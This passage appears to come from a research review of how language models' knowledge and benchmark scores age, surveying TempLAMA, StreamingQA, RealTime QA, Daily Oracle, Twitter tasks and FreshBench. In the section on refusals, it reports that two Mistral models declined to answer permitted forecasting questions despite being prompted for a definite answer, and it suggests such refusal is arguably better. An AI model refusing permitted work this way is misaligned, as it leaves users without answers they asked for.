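Many officials stay in office from one year to the next, so a model can answer some of these questions correctly by repeating an old answer. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) examined this more closely in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, using TempLAMA, their test of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements for the years 2010 to 2020, built from the public database Wikidata. The statements cover nine kinds of fact that often change, such as a person's employer or a team's head coach. For example, the correct completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019.

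They took Google's T5 and trained it further on news from 2010 to 2018 in three ways:

| Further training on news from 2010–2018 | F1 on facts from 2010–2018 | F1 on facts from 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model, with the year at the start of each text | 29.6 | 22.2 |

Adding the year helped a little on the training period and slightly more on the two years after it. But Dhingra and colleagues found that no model could predict the facts that changed after 2018. The dates only helped the model keep giving the old answer where it was still right.

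One of the paper's examples looks like an exception, because the model trained with dates correctly named the Brexit Party, which launched in early 2019, as Nigel Farage's party that year. But T5's original pretraining used web text from April 2019, so the answer may already have been in its data.

The dated model learned something about which facts are likely to change. Dhingra and colleagues asked it about years up to 2029 and measured the probability it gave to the answer that was right in 2018. That probability fell faster for facts that had several answers between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that had only one.

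### Recalling the news and reading it

Lazaridou and colleagues also found a case where an older model did as well as a newer one. They used 10,000 questions about 2009 articles from NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, and put the article in the prompt. A model trained on news up to the end of 2008 and another trained up to the end of 2009 both had an F1 of 0.47. This test is easy for an outdated model because it can copy the answers from the article, and its training data ends at most a year before the article was published.

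In StreamingQA, Liška and colleagues compared recall, search and reading on the same questions. They started with about 11 million news articles from 2007 to 2020 and gave every question a date on which someone might have asked it. About half of the test questions concern articles from the month before that date, and the rest concern articles from any time since 2007. A large language model wrote about 28,000 of the test questions, and people wrote another 8,800. A question entered the dataset only if three annotators agreed that it was factual, grammatical and unambiguous.

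The table shows F1, multiplied by 100, on the machine-written questions about the previous month's news:

| What the model receives | Trained on news up to the end of 2019 | Trained on news up to the end of 2020 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 18.2 | 23.9 | 5.7 |
| The question and 64 passages from a search | 56.2 | 57.0 | 0.8 |
| The question and the right passage | 72.7 | 73.4 | 0.7 |

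The model in the first row has a different design from the model in the other two rows, so only comparisons within a row are exact. The missing year lowered recall by about a quarter but hardly affected reading. People scored 77.4 when answering from the passage, so both readers were close to human performance.

The search system's performance depended on whether its store contained the new articles. When the store ended one quarter before the questions, the older model's F1 was only 34.1. Giving the search component the dates of questions and articles also helped. The typical article it found was 1,101 days away from the right one without the dates and 41 days away with them.

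Retraining on 2020 news raised F1 by 2.9 points in a weaker system built on the same model as in the first row. Liška and colleagues explain that an up-to-date model can partly compensate for retrieval errors.

Every model's closed-book scores are low. The older model had an F1 of 18.2 on questions about 2020 news, which it had never trained on, but only 15.8 on questions about earlier news, most of which it had trained on. Many of its points must have come from likely guesses, since F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. The difference between the older and newer models is therefore more informative than either score alone. Continued pretraining on each month of 2020 raised the older model's F1 to 22.9, which closed most of this difference.

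### Weekly news quizzes

For recent models such as GPT-5.6, StreamingQA can test only recall, so testing them on unfamiliar news requires newer questions. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *RealTime QA*, collected multiple-choice questions each week from the news quizzes of CNN, *The Week* and *USA Today*, and tested models as soon as the questions appeared. Over the first year, to June 2023, they gathered 1,470 questions. A version of GPT-3 scored:

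| What GPT-3 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 44.9% |
| Passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia | 43.9% |
| News articles from a Google search | 66.5% |

The closed-book score is surprisingly high for a model that couldn't have trained on any of this news. About 12% of the questions need no recent information, such as where a baseball player in the news was born. If GPT-3 had answered all of those correctly and guessed at random among four options on the rest, it would have scored about 34%. It probably gained the other 11 points by ruling out implausible options. So a score well above chance on later news doesn't show that a model has information about the events.

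The researchers answered 96.7% of a sample of the questions correctly using a search engine. When they checked GPT-3's written answers from the first six weeks, 34% were wrong because the search had not found the right information, and 13% because the model had misread what the search found.

In *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later gave GPT-4 Turbo questions from RealTime QA without any articles. They extended the collection to September 2024 so that it covered quizzes from before and after the model's stated cutoff of December 2023. Accuracy was higher on older questions and dropped sharply around March 2023, nine months before that cutoff. They suggest that the model's knowledge from some sources ends earlier than its developer states.

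Quizzes can also become harder, which would lower every model's score, and Glockner and colleagues had no control model to rule this out. They take the decline in accuracy over time across all the models they tested as strong evidence that the models' knowledge was becoming less useful. A drop at a different date for each model, matching its own training data, would be better evidence.

### A new set of questions every day

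Daily Oracle, which Dai and colleagues published at the ICML conference in 2025, phrases every question as a forecast. Language models write the questions automatically from the articles of five American news organisations: CBS News, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR. For each day since January 2020, the process is:

1. A program picks six articles, three at random and three from the day's most reported stories.
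2. A model summarises each article and identifies what was new that day. Articles without a new event drop out.
3. A stronger model writes two true/false questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and two multiple-choice questions. All are in the future tense and name a date.
4. The stronger model adds three wrong options to each multiple-choice question.
5. A model rates each question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, including whether the answer is correct and whether it was unknown before the article appeared. Only questions with at least 13 of the 14 points remain.

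By the end of 2024 this had produced 31,510 questions, 16,783 of them true/false and 14,727 multiple choice.

Four people checked 60 of the questions. Their overall verdicts matched the model's in 85% of cases, but they hardly agreed with one another on whether a question was unanswerable before publication. Their agreement on this was 0.02, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A question is a forecast only if it meets this criterion, and at least one published example does not. It asks how many US states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse would cross, which astronomers had calculated years earlier. Some of the later questions therefore test recall even in a model whose training ended before the article appeared.

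Dai and colleagues first tested eight models without giving them any articles. Over the five years, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice. These are declines of 13.9 and 6.6 percentage points. The paper gives them as 21.55% and 11.33%, which are relative to the starting scores.

Random guessing would score 50% on the true/false questions and 25% on multiple choice. So by the end of 2024, the models appear to have lost nearly all their advantage over chance on true/false questions while keeping most of it on multiple choice. Dai and colleagues suggest that the wrong multiple-choice options, which a language model invented, may be less plausible than the correct answers. Their scoring of refusals is also part of the explanation.

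### Refusals and the balance of answers

Dai and colleagues prompted the models to give a definite answer, but Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B declined to predict the future on roughly 10–30% of the true/false questions, and did so more often when the questions were newer. The other models rarely refused. The researchers count every refusal as an error because it doesn't help a user who wants a prediction.

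This rule can push a model's score below chance. A model that refuses 28% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest scores 36%. Mixtral's refusal rate ranged from 14% to 28%, and its accuracy in 2024 was 36.0%, so it may have done no worse than chance on the questions it answered. The rule rewards guessing over refusing, even though refusing is arguably the better response when a model has no information about an event.

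Without the two Mistral models, average accuracy on true/false questions fell by 9.5 points, from 66.7% in 2020 to 57.2% in 2024, compared with 11.9 points for all eight models. Dai and colleagues report that accuracy also declines when they leave out refusals, so refusals account for only part of the fall.

The share of true/false questions whose right answer was "yes" also changed slightly. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), which uses Daily Oracle questions up to June 2025 to test methods of updating models, reports that this share was 53.4% for questions from before 2024 and almost exactly half for later ones. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore lose 3.5 points of accuracy between the two periods, even though its answers use no knowledge of the news. For this reason, the study reports an F1 averaged over both answers instead of accuracy.

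### Does accuracy fall faster after the cutoff?

Dai and colleagues conclude that many models' performance declines moderately on questions from before their training cutoff and more steeply on questions from after it. The table gives the average yearly change for the five models with known cutoffs. These are again relative changes, so a fall from 50% to 45% appears as −10%.

| Model | Cutoff | True/false, before | True/false, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
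|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.8% | −12.4% | −6.3% | −11.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.8% | −2.0% | −4.2% | −18.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.3% | −3.4% | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | −2.0% | −6.5% | −2.2% | −1.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | −1.4% | −3.7% | −4.5% | −4.1% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly fits the description on both kinds of question. GPT-4 shows the largest change on multiple choice, but its decline on true/false questions slowed after the cutoff. Six of the ten comparisons show a steeper decline after the cutoff, only one more than chance would produce, and one of those six is GPT-3.5's change from +0.1% to −0.3%.

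The figures are also hard to interpret. In the table, GPT-3.5's multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed before or after its cutoff, yet Dai and colleagues give its average change over all five years as −3.1% a year, so the overall figure cannot simply combine the other two. The period after the cutoff is only eight months for Claude and five for Gemma.

Dai and colleagues also fit a straight line to each model's multiple-choice accuracy from 2020 onwards, refitting it after adding each new month. For Llama 3 8B, the slope steepened from about −0.06 points a month near its cutoff to −0.13 by the end of 2023. The table, however, shows Llama's multiple-choice accuracy declining more slowly after the cutoff than before. The two results may disagree partly because each fitted line still includes the early years. If accuracy drops once and then stays low, each further low month can make the line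 steeper even though accuracy has stopped falling.

Comparing two models on the same questions gives better evidence, because harder questions should affect both. Claude's training data ran a year longer than GPT-4's. These are their multiple-choice scores:

| Year of the question | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74.3% | 66.8% | 7.6 |
| 2023 | 69.4% | 56.4% | 13.0 |
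| 2024 | 61.8% | 51.6% | 10.2 |

Claude's lead was largest in 2023, when its training data covered the whole year and GPT-4's covered only the first four months. The lead shrank in 2024, when Claude's data ran out too. This pattern is consistent with a cutoff effect of about 5 points. But it doesn't appear on true/false questions, where Claude's lead fell from 17.7 points in 2022 to 13.8 in 2023 and 7.4 in 2024.

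Individual models' cutoffs don't explain all of the decline. Accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 for all eight models, especially on multiple choice, although only GPT-3.5's training data ended then. Dai and colleagues think that pretraining data from the web may contain more text from before that date than from after it. The language model that wrote the wrong options also had a cutoff, so the questions themselves may have changed, which Dai and colleagues list as a possible source of bias.

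Dai and colleagues also tested models on true/false questions that people had submitted to forecasting sites. Accuracy went up and down without a clear trend, much as Zhu and colleagues found with a smaller set from one such site. Dai and colleagues attribute this to poor questions, a changing mix of topics and a shortage of early questions. The shortage alone would be enough to hide a trend. Before October 2022, there were only about 26 usable questions a month, so chance alone typically moves a month's accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

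### Searching for earlier news

Recent articles should help models predict an answer, even if none of the articles contains it. Dai and colleagues gave the models up to five articles found by keyword search, all published before the day the answer became known. In some runs, they set an earlier cutoff date for the articles, which imitates a search system whose articles are out of date.

One question was how Uber and Lyft would respond if Minnesota's proposed rules on drivers' pay became law in 2024. Without articles, Mixtral answered that the companies would reduce their services. With articles up to March 2024, including one from 2023 about an earlier threat by Uber to cut most of its service in the state, it correctly answered that they would plan to leave.

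Mixtral did better overall when it could use more recent articles, but its accuracy dropped as soon as the questions were dated after the newest article allowed. Part of the benefit came from fewer refusals, which fell from 14–28% to 3–15%. Guessing alone on the questions it no longer refused would have added about 6 points.

Search did not help every model. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles if they ended before its training data did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally did worse with articles, perhaps because its training data already covered more than they contained. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) describes a related problem with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that come with passages. Including an outdated passage often led models to give an old answer even when they seemed to have learned the newer one. Kasai and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-3 tends to give an outdated answer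 when the search results don't contain the right one.

Accuracy declined over the five years whatever the date limit on the articles. Recent background articles can narrow the range of likely outcomes, but the model still has to predict the answer because the articles don't contain it.

### Why does accuracy decline even with the right article?

In their last test, Dai and colleagues gave each model the article the question came from. Most models then reached around 90% accuracy, but most still did somewhat worse on newer questions. Dai and colleagues infer that the models process recent text less well because their internal representations of language are out of date, and that continued pretraining is needed even when search works perfectly.

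Daily Oracle gives one model different questions from different years, whereas the NewsQA and StreamingQA studies gave two models the same questions and found that the older model read new articles practically as well as the newer one. This difference could explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Dai and colleagues measured deterioration, as defined earlier, which can come from harder articles or questions, while the other two studies measured adaptation. Daily Oracle's questions are known to have changed in October 2024, when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 in writing them.

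Memory may also raise the scores on older questions. If the article is confusing or the question badly written, a model that trained on reports of a 2021 event can answer from memory, which it can't do for an event after its cutoff. The supplied-article test would then measure recall as well as reading, except in the last years. To exclude such help from their own benchmark, Glockner and colleagues had a model invent the news events, people and organisations.

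The studies also differ in their tasks and in how outdated the models were. The answer to a NewsQA question is a phrase copied from the text, while Daily Oracle requires a choice between options designed to mislead. Daily Oracle's questions are also phrased as if the event were still to come. Some models responded to that phrasing even when the text they were given contained the answer, and Mixtral still refused 0.5–4.2% of the questions. The outdated models in NewsQA and StreamingQA were at most a year behind, but GPT-3.5 was more than three years behind by the end of Daily Oracle. Reading may suffer only after several years. This can't explain much of the decline for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though, because all but eight months of the questions fall within its training period.

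Outdated representations are therefore only one possible explanation, and direct comparisons suggest that their effect is not large over short gaps. Giving the same recent articles to an older and a newer version of one model would test for an effect over longer gaps.

Results from newer models suggest that they can read recent news without serious difficulty. *OKBench* generates questions from fresh news articles, and people answered only 10% of them correctly before reading the article. Models with more than about 3 or 4 billion weights scored almost perfectly when they were given the article.

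Commercial chatbots now answer most news questions correctly even when they aren't given the article. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 150 new questions a day for two weeks, drawn from news in six regions. Average accuracy was 88.1%, with Gemini 3 Flash getting about 1 in 22 questions wrong and GPT-5 about 1 in 7. GPT-5's stated cutoff is September 2024, more than a year before the test, so it must have found most of these answers in current articles. When RealTime QA began in 2022, the best systems with search scored roughly 60%, although on different questions.

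## What changes when the gap is only months?

A classifier whose score drops 30 points over five years is clearly out of date. Over a few weeks or months, age alone usually lowers the score by a few percent or less, and a big news story, a change in the proportions of labels, or an unlucky choice of test items can change it just as much. Short gaps still matter because every model goes through them before it reaches the long ones.

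### Five tasks on Twitter

Ushio and Camacho-Collados measured the loss on five tasks with labelled English tweets. They fine-tuned ten models, ranging from 123 million to 354 million weights, on the out-of-time and in-time training sets described earlier. The loss in the table is the average score with in-time training minus the average with out-of-time training, in points of accuracy or F1. The last column is calculated from the dataset sizes.

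| Task | Last training tweets | Test tweets | Average loss | Share of in-time training data from the test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 3 March 2015 | 4–14 March 2015 | 4.5 | 32% |
| Finding names and their types (entity recognition) | 30 August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 2.4 | 31% |
| Deciding whether a name refers to a given thing (entity disambiguation) | 27 August 2021 | 28 August to 28 November 2021 | 1.7 | 46% |
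| Assigning topics, such as sports or music | 30 August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Telling positive from negative tweets (sentiment) | 31 December 2016 | 2018 | −0.1 | 17% |

The losses do not grow with the time gap. The largest loss, 4.5 points, is for hate speech, where the test covers only the 11 days after the last training tweet. A loss of that size is about 66 extra mistakes on the 1,475 test tweets. For sentiment, the test tweets are one to two years newer than the training data, but the average loss is practically zero.

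Ushio and Camacho-Collados attribute the pattern to names and events. Two of the tasks with clear losses are about names, and the hate speech tweets came from searches for particular events. By contrast, a model can usually recognise a tweet's sentiment from ordinary words. The best support for this explanation is that entity recognition lost three times as much as topic classification, even though both tasks use the same collection of tweets over nearly the same dates.

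The ranking may be partly due to the test's design. Except in entity disambiguation, the losses were larger where the in-time models had trained on more tweets from the test period (last column). The evidence on topics is also unclear, because the paper calls the effect not significant in its summary but significant on average in its results section.

Outdated pretraining text does not seem to be the main cause. If it were, models that had already pretrained on text from the test period should gain less from in-time labels. Ushio and Camacho-Collados could check this on three tasks, because the pretraining text of all ten models covers the test periods for hate speech and sentiment. Four models had pretraining text from the test period of the other three tasks and six did not:

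| Task | Average gain from in-time labels, pretraining covers the test period | Average gain, pretraining ends earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Entity disambiguation | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Topics | 2.0% | 0.6% |

The groups hardly differed on the two tasks about names. On topics, the models with newer pretraining text gained more from in-time labels, not less. The groups also differ in size and in the amount and kind of their training text, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

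### When one event fills the test period

To find out what had gone wrong, Ushio and Camacho-Collados looked for tweets that models got wrong after out-of-time training but right after in-time training. They trained ten models three times each, so a tweet could be corrected up to 30 times. In-time training corrected the same tweet all 30 times for 44 tweets in the disambiguation task and 15 in the hate speech task.

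The paper's corrected hate speech examples are about *My Kitchen Rules*, a television cooking contest. One calls a contestant named Kat an awful person, which is not labelled as hate speech in the dataset. The disambiguation examples come from fans of two television series, one Japanese and one Indian, that were on air during the test period. In one example, the model has to decide whether "Aoki" refers to a Japanese manga series. Without any tweets about the show, it has little evidence to use.

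These examples illustrate the explanation more than they prove it, because the researchers selected the tweets that in-time training helped most. They did not count the tweets on which it made predictions worse. For sentiment, there must have been many of these, because in-time training corrected the top ten tweets in 13.6 of 30 runs on average but brought no overall gain.

Label proportions explain part of the loss for hate speech, since balancing them cut the average gain from 5.2% to 3.1%. (The 5.2% is relative to the out-of-time accuracy; the table gives the same effect as 4.5 points.) Balancing cut the average gain from 4.6% to 0.2% for the three large models, but only from 5.5% to 4.3% for the other seven. Larger models may need fewer examples of a new topic, but with so few models the difference could also be chance.

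Label proportions cannot explain the tweet about Kat. The in-time sets contained more hateful tweets, which should make a classifier more likely to label a tweet hateful, but the in-time models no longer labelled this harmless tweet hateful. They had probably learned how viewers of the show talked about its contestants.

This kind of loss differs from the gradual change in language that studies over many years measure. The meaning of ordinary words hardly changes within 11 days, but an episode of a television show can account for half of the conversation. Randomly splitting the tweets from those days also puts tweets about the same scene, perhaps even by the same person, in both the training and the test data. Each task has only one test period, so we can't tell whether another 11 days would have produced a similar loss.

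In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) compared two classifiers for detecting hate speech in Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. One was AlBERTo, a version of BERT pretrained on Italian tweets, and the other was a support vector machine, an older method that needs no pretraining. They trained both on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over those six months, the F1 for hateful tweets fell by 22.7 points for AlBERTo and 28.4 points for the support vector machine.

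These falls are far larger than the 4.5 points on English tweets, but they come from comparing one classifier's scores on different months. Hateful tweets also became rarer over the period, and that alone lowers F1. Suppose a classifier catches 70% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 20% of tweets are hateful, its F1 is 67. If the share drops to 10%, its F1 drops to 54, even though the classifier's error rate on each kind of tweet is unchanged. The Italian results fit this pattern, because precision (the share of flagged tweets that really were hateful) fell while the share of hateful tweets caught tended to rise.

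The researchers also trained new classifiers for each month, using either the previous month's tweets or those from all earlier months. Their scores also tended to fall, but by less, so part of the original fall comes from the later months themselves and part from the age of the training data. Florio and colleagues conclude that AlBERTo is "highly sensitive" to the age of its fine-tuning data. Adding the 2015–2017 tweets to the recent ones tended to lower AlBERTo's scores, while the older method benefited from the extra examples.

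They estimate that fine-tuning data should be at most six months older than the tweets it will be used on. But their monthly collection covers only six months, and the next most recent training tweets date from 2017, so they could not test a limit of nine months or a year.

A comparison of word frequencies shows that a different news story supplied the most distinctive words in nearly every month. In December 2018, "compact" appeared almost four times as often as in an average month because of a dispute over a United Nations agreement on migration. By January, the dominant topic was the *Sea Watch*, a rescue ship that the Italian government refused to let into port. A classifier trained in December would have learned words tied to a dispute that was already ending.

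### Updating a model every three months

Predicting text gives a steadier measure than labelled tasks do, because every word is a test. Loureiro and colleagues used 300,000 tweets for each quarter of 2020 and 2021, about 200 times as many as in the English hate speech test. The 13.7% rise in pseudo-perplexity reported earlier is the last result in a series. In the table, the "older model" is the one updated to March 2020, and the "updated model" is the one trained on data up to the end of the test quarter.

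| Test tweets | Older model | Updated model | Older model's rise since early 2020 | Older model compared with updated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | 4.52 | 4.52 | – | – |
| April–June 2020 | 4.63 | 4.44 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| July–September 2020 | 4.70 | 4.45 | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| October–December 2020 | 4.69 | 4.36 | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| January–March 2021 | 4.86 | 4.44 | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| April–June 2021 | 4.95 | 4.45 | 9.5% | 11.4% |
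| July–September 2021 | 5.04 | 4.42 | 11.5% | 14.0% |
| October–December 2021 | 5.14 | 4.46 | 13.7% | 15.2% |

Tweets from late 2020 were easier to predict, and every later model scored better on them than on any other quarter. The model updated to the end of 2021 scored 2.1% worse on tweets from early 2021 than on those from late 2020, although both were well within its training period. This is why the older model, judged by its own scores, seems to stop ageing in late 2020 and then age suddenly at the start of 2021. The last column shows no such pause. A difference in difficulty between neighbouring quarters can therefore be as large as the effect of three months of age. Such differences matter less over several years, because the effect of age keeps growing.

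The last column combines the benefit of newer tweets with the benefit of having more tweets after each update. To separate the two, Loureiro and colleagues trained another model with twice as many tweets from the third quarter of 2021, so that it had trained on the same number of tweets as the model updated to the fourth quarter. On tweets from the fourth quarter, the ordinary third-quarter model scored 4.565, the one with the doubled data 4.534 and the fourth-quarter model 4.463. About 30% of the improvement from updating therefore came from having more tweets and about 70% from having newer ones. With the amount of data equal, the model that was one quarter out of date scored 1.6% worse.

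That loss is small, and it was measured with only one training run per model. But all seven quarterly updates improved the score on the newest tweets, by between 2.2% and 4.0%, and seven improvements in a row would rarely happen by chance.

The largest of these improvements came in the second quarter of 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread around the world. The model updated to June 2020 scored 4.44 on tweets from that quarter. The next two models had trained on more tweets but scored 4.53 and 4.52, about 2% worse. The language of those first months was unusual enough that training on later tweets made the models worse at predicting it.

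Loureiro and colleagues also had the models fill in missing words. For "I keep forgetting to bring a …", the early-2020 model's top prediction was "bag". The next two models' top prediction was "mask", but from the end of 2020 "mask" was no longer among the top three. For "Looking forward to watching … Game tonight!", only the model updated to the end of 2021 predicted "Squid", after the Korean series *Squid Game*. Some short-term changes last and others reverse within months, so a model that is only slightly out of date can be wrong about the present, either because it learned a habit that has since faded or because it predates a new one.

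### Does the time of year matter?

Some reversals happen every year, as with holidays, elections and sports seasons. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* reports yearly and monthly results on the same kind of news text, so the two can be compared. In the yearly results, each year between the training and test text raised the perplexity of the smallest T5 model by about 1.7% on news and 4.5% on tweets. Spread evenly over twelve months, the increase on news would be about 0.14% a month, too small for an ordinary test to detect.

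The monthly grid does show the seasonal cycle mentioned earlier. The researchers compared each perplexity with the mean:

- When the training and test articles came from the same month of the same year, perplexity was 4.36 below the mean.
- For the same month in different years, it was 0.04 above the mean.
- For pairs that shared neither the month nor the year, it was 0.77 above the mean.

Training on the right month of the wrong year therefore lowered perplexity by only about 0.7. The paper gives no average for pairs of different months in the same year, but it can be estimated because deviations from the mean add up to zero. If the grid covers all 60 months from 2012 to 2016, those pairs must average about 2.7 below the mean. Articles from any month of the right year would then be much more useful than articles from the right month of another year. The seasonal cycle is still real, since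 the changes that fine-tuning made to the models' weights had the same twelve-month pattern.

The monthly differences are larger than the yearly ones would suggest. A T5 model fine-tuned on articles from 2012 had a perplexity of 35.72 on articles from 2016, only 2.2 higher than a model fine-tuned on 2016. In the monthly grid, models fine-tuned on an unrelated month had a perplexity 5.1 higher, on average, than models fine-tuned on the test month. One reason may be that a model fine-tuned on the test month has trained on reports of the same stories that appear in the test articles. A model fine-tuned on a whole year benefits less from this, because only about a twelfth of its training text comes from any given month. The monthly models may also have had fewer articles to train on, which would raise all their perplexities and the differences between them.

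How finely a study divides time can change the size of the performance loss it reports. When researchers compare an old model with one trained on data from the same month as the test, the reported loss includes the newer model's advantage of having trained on that month's news, which no system in use has.

### Forecasting questions over 20 months

Questions about future events are a much noisier measure, because each question gives only one right or wrong answer. FreshBench, the benchmark of Zhu and colleagues, has 2,769 questions from Good Judgment Open, a site where people forecast the news. One asks what President Biden's approval rating would be on 7 June 2024 and offers a list of ranges. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy in two-month slices from January 2023 to August 2024. The table shows two versions of GPT-4 over the months when both were available:

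| Version of GPT-4 | Before release | Nov–Dec 2023 | Jan–Feb 2024 | Mar–Apr 2024 | May–Jun 2024 | Jul–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 60% | 38% | 48% | 40% | 35% | 36% |
| November 2023 | 66% | 45% | 39% | 36% | 47% | 43% |

Both versions did much worse on questions from after their release, but the meaning of that drop depends on when their training data actually ended. After the drop, neither version declined steadily. Between March–April and May–June 2024, the older version's score fell 5 points and the newer one's rose 11, though both answered the same questions. A change in question difficulty would probably have moved both scores in the same direction.

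Chance is a more likely explanation. The older version's accuracy fell from 60% before release to 48% in early 2024, but the drop was not statistically significant, which suggests that this slice contained only a few dozen questions. With 50 questions, chance typically moves an accuracy near 50% by about 7 points.

Daily Oracle, by contrast, shows a fairly steady decline over five years. The two results are compatible because, at the average rates reported earlier, a model would lose about 5 points on true/false questions or 2 on multiple choice in 20 months, which is less than the chance variation in a single slice of 50 questions.

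Dai and colleagues, who built Daily Oracle, attribute the fluctuations to the weaknesses of forecasting-site questions described earlier. They sampled 50 questions at random from five such sites and considered only 28% well defined. The rest lacked a date ("Will Jamaica beat Mexico?"), were about the asker's private life or had no clear answer.

Dai and colleagues' own tests on two sets of true/false questions from the sites support part of this explanation. One set had 12,438 questions, nearly as many as the Daily Oracle set they compared it with, so an overall shortage of questions cannot explain its result. The other had 3,232 questions left after filtering, so poor quality is unlikely to explain its result. Sparse early coverage and the changing mix of subjects affect both sets. But FreshBench draws on a single site, and Dai and colleagues did not rate its questions separately. FreshBench's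 short period and small slices are enough to hide a decline of the size they found.

FreshBench also tests how well models predict new text, and the type of text matters more than the month it was written. Bits per character rose gradually on newer BBC news articles, which means models predicted them less well, but stayed flat on new Wikipedia articles. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify about 500 items from the two sources, it judged 92% of the BBC items to be about recent matters and 98% of the Wikipedia items to be about historical ones. A new article about the history of India, for example, contains little information that an older model lacks.

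Scientific papers became easier for language models to predict around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suggest that researchers had begun to write more like ChatGPT, whose use peaked that month. The timing is weak evidence for this explanation, since researchers usually spend months on a paper. Anyone who had tested a model only on papers from before and after that month would have concluded that the model's predictions improved over time.

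### How quickly does a benchmark score go out of date?

Short-term changes also affect people who choose models by their benchmark scores. A score measures how well a model did on questions from certain dates, and the model may do better or worse on newer questions even if all the questions predate its cutoff. Thomas and colleagues therefore asked how well past scores predict the next one. They used the 19 open models and model variants and the 12 dated benchmarks described earlier, but left two benchmarks with poor dates out of the monthly analysis.

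In a month-by-month comparison of scores between 1 and 48 months old, older scores predicted less well. The typical error rose almost in a straight line with the age of the scores, and large errors rose most. The 90th-percentile error was 2.5 points higher with the oldest scores than with the newest. The comparison showed no age at which scores suddenly became useless.

Benchmarks usually combine questions from all dates into one average. Thomas and colleagues compared that practice with several alternatives. The table gives the average error, in points, when predicting a model's score in the next year or month:

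| Basis of the prediction | Error for the next year | Error for the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Average that gives recent scores more weight (exponential smoothing) | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained model for forecasting series of numbers | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Forecasting from the latest score instead of the full average cuts the error by about a third when the gap is years and about a fifth when it is months. The more elaborate methods add little or nothing over years, but over months every forecasting method tested did better than the latest score alone.

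The number of examples probably explains this difference. The scientific citation test described earlier has 5,000 examples a year but only about 400 a month, so chance can move a monthly score by around 2 points. The latest month is the most relevant, but it also includes random variation specific to that month. Averaging several recent months removes some of this variation and is still fairly up to date.

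Scores become outdated faster on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Thomas and colleagues analysed the published results of 28 models and found that predicting from the latest month's scores, instead of the average of all earlier months, cut the error from 15.5 to 8.5 points. Twelve-month-old scores gave more than twice the error of one-month-old scores. Part of this could be because some models had trained on some of the problems, but the latest month was still clearly more accurate when the researchers used only problems from after each model's training cutoff.

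The remaining error of 8.5 points may come mostly from chance rather than rapid change. LiveCodeBench has about 44 problems a month. If a model solves half of them, its scores in two different months would differ by about 8 points on average through chance alone.

Predicting scores more accurately does not always lead to a better choice of model. It did at yearly resolution, where choosing the model with the best latest score, or the best forecast, roughly halved how often the chosen model turned out more than two points worse than the best one. At monthly resolution, choosing by the latest score gave worse results than choosing by the average of all past scores, even though the latest score was the more accurate predictor.

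For example, suppose model A usually scores 70 and model B 68, and both lose 5 points when the questions become harder. The latest scores, 65 and 63, predict next month's results far better than the old averages do, but both methods rank A first. Now suppose A was also unlucky last month and scored 62. Its latest score still predicts its next result better than the old average of 70 does, but the latest scores now wrongly rank B first.

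Thomas and colleagues checked this by splitting each error into a part shared by all 19 models, which cannot affect their ranking, and a part specific to each model. Removing the shared part reduced the latest score's advantage over the full average from 35.1% to 25.5% for years, and from 19.8% to 3.3% for months. The latest month therefore mostly adds information about how hard the current questions are. Chronos-2, which uses the whole series of past scores, kept a 23.3% advantage for months and did improve the choice of model.

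## Does a fall in scores after the training cutoff show that a model is out of date?

To measure how far a model's scores fall in the first few months after its training data ends, a researcher has to know which month that is. Developers do not always give a single date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page from September 2026, separates the "training data cutoff" from the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. News from May 2025 is therefore three months past the reliable cutoff but two months before the training data ends.

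### Why training text can be older than the cutoff

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *effective cutoff* for the date of the version of a source that a model matches most closely. One model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia and news. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured models' perplexity on the opening of each version. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions gave it the lowest perplexity.

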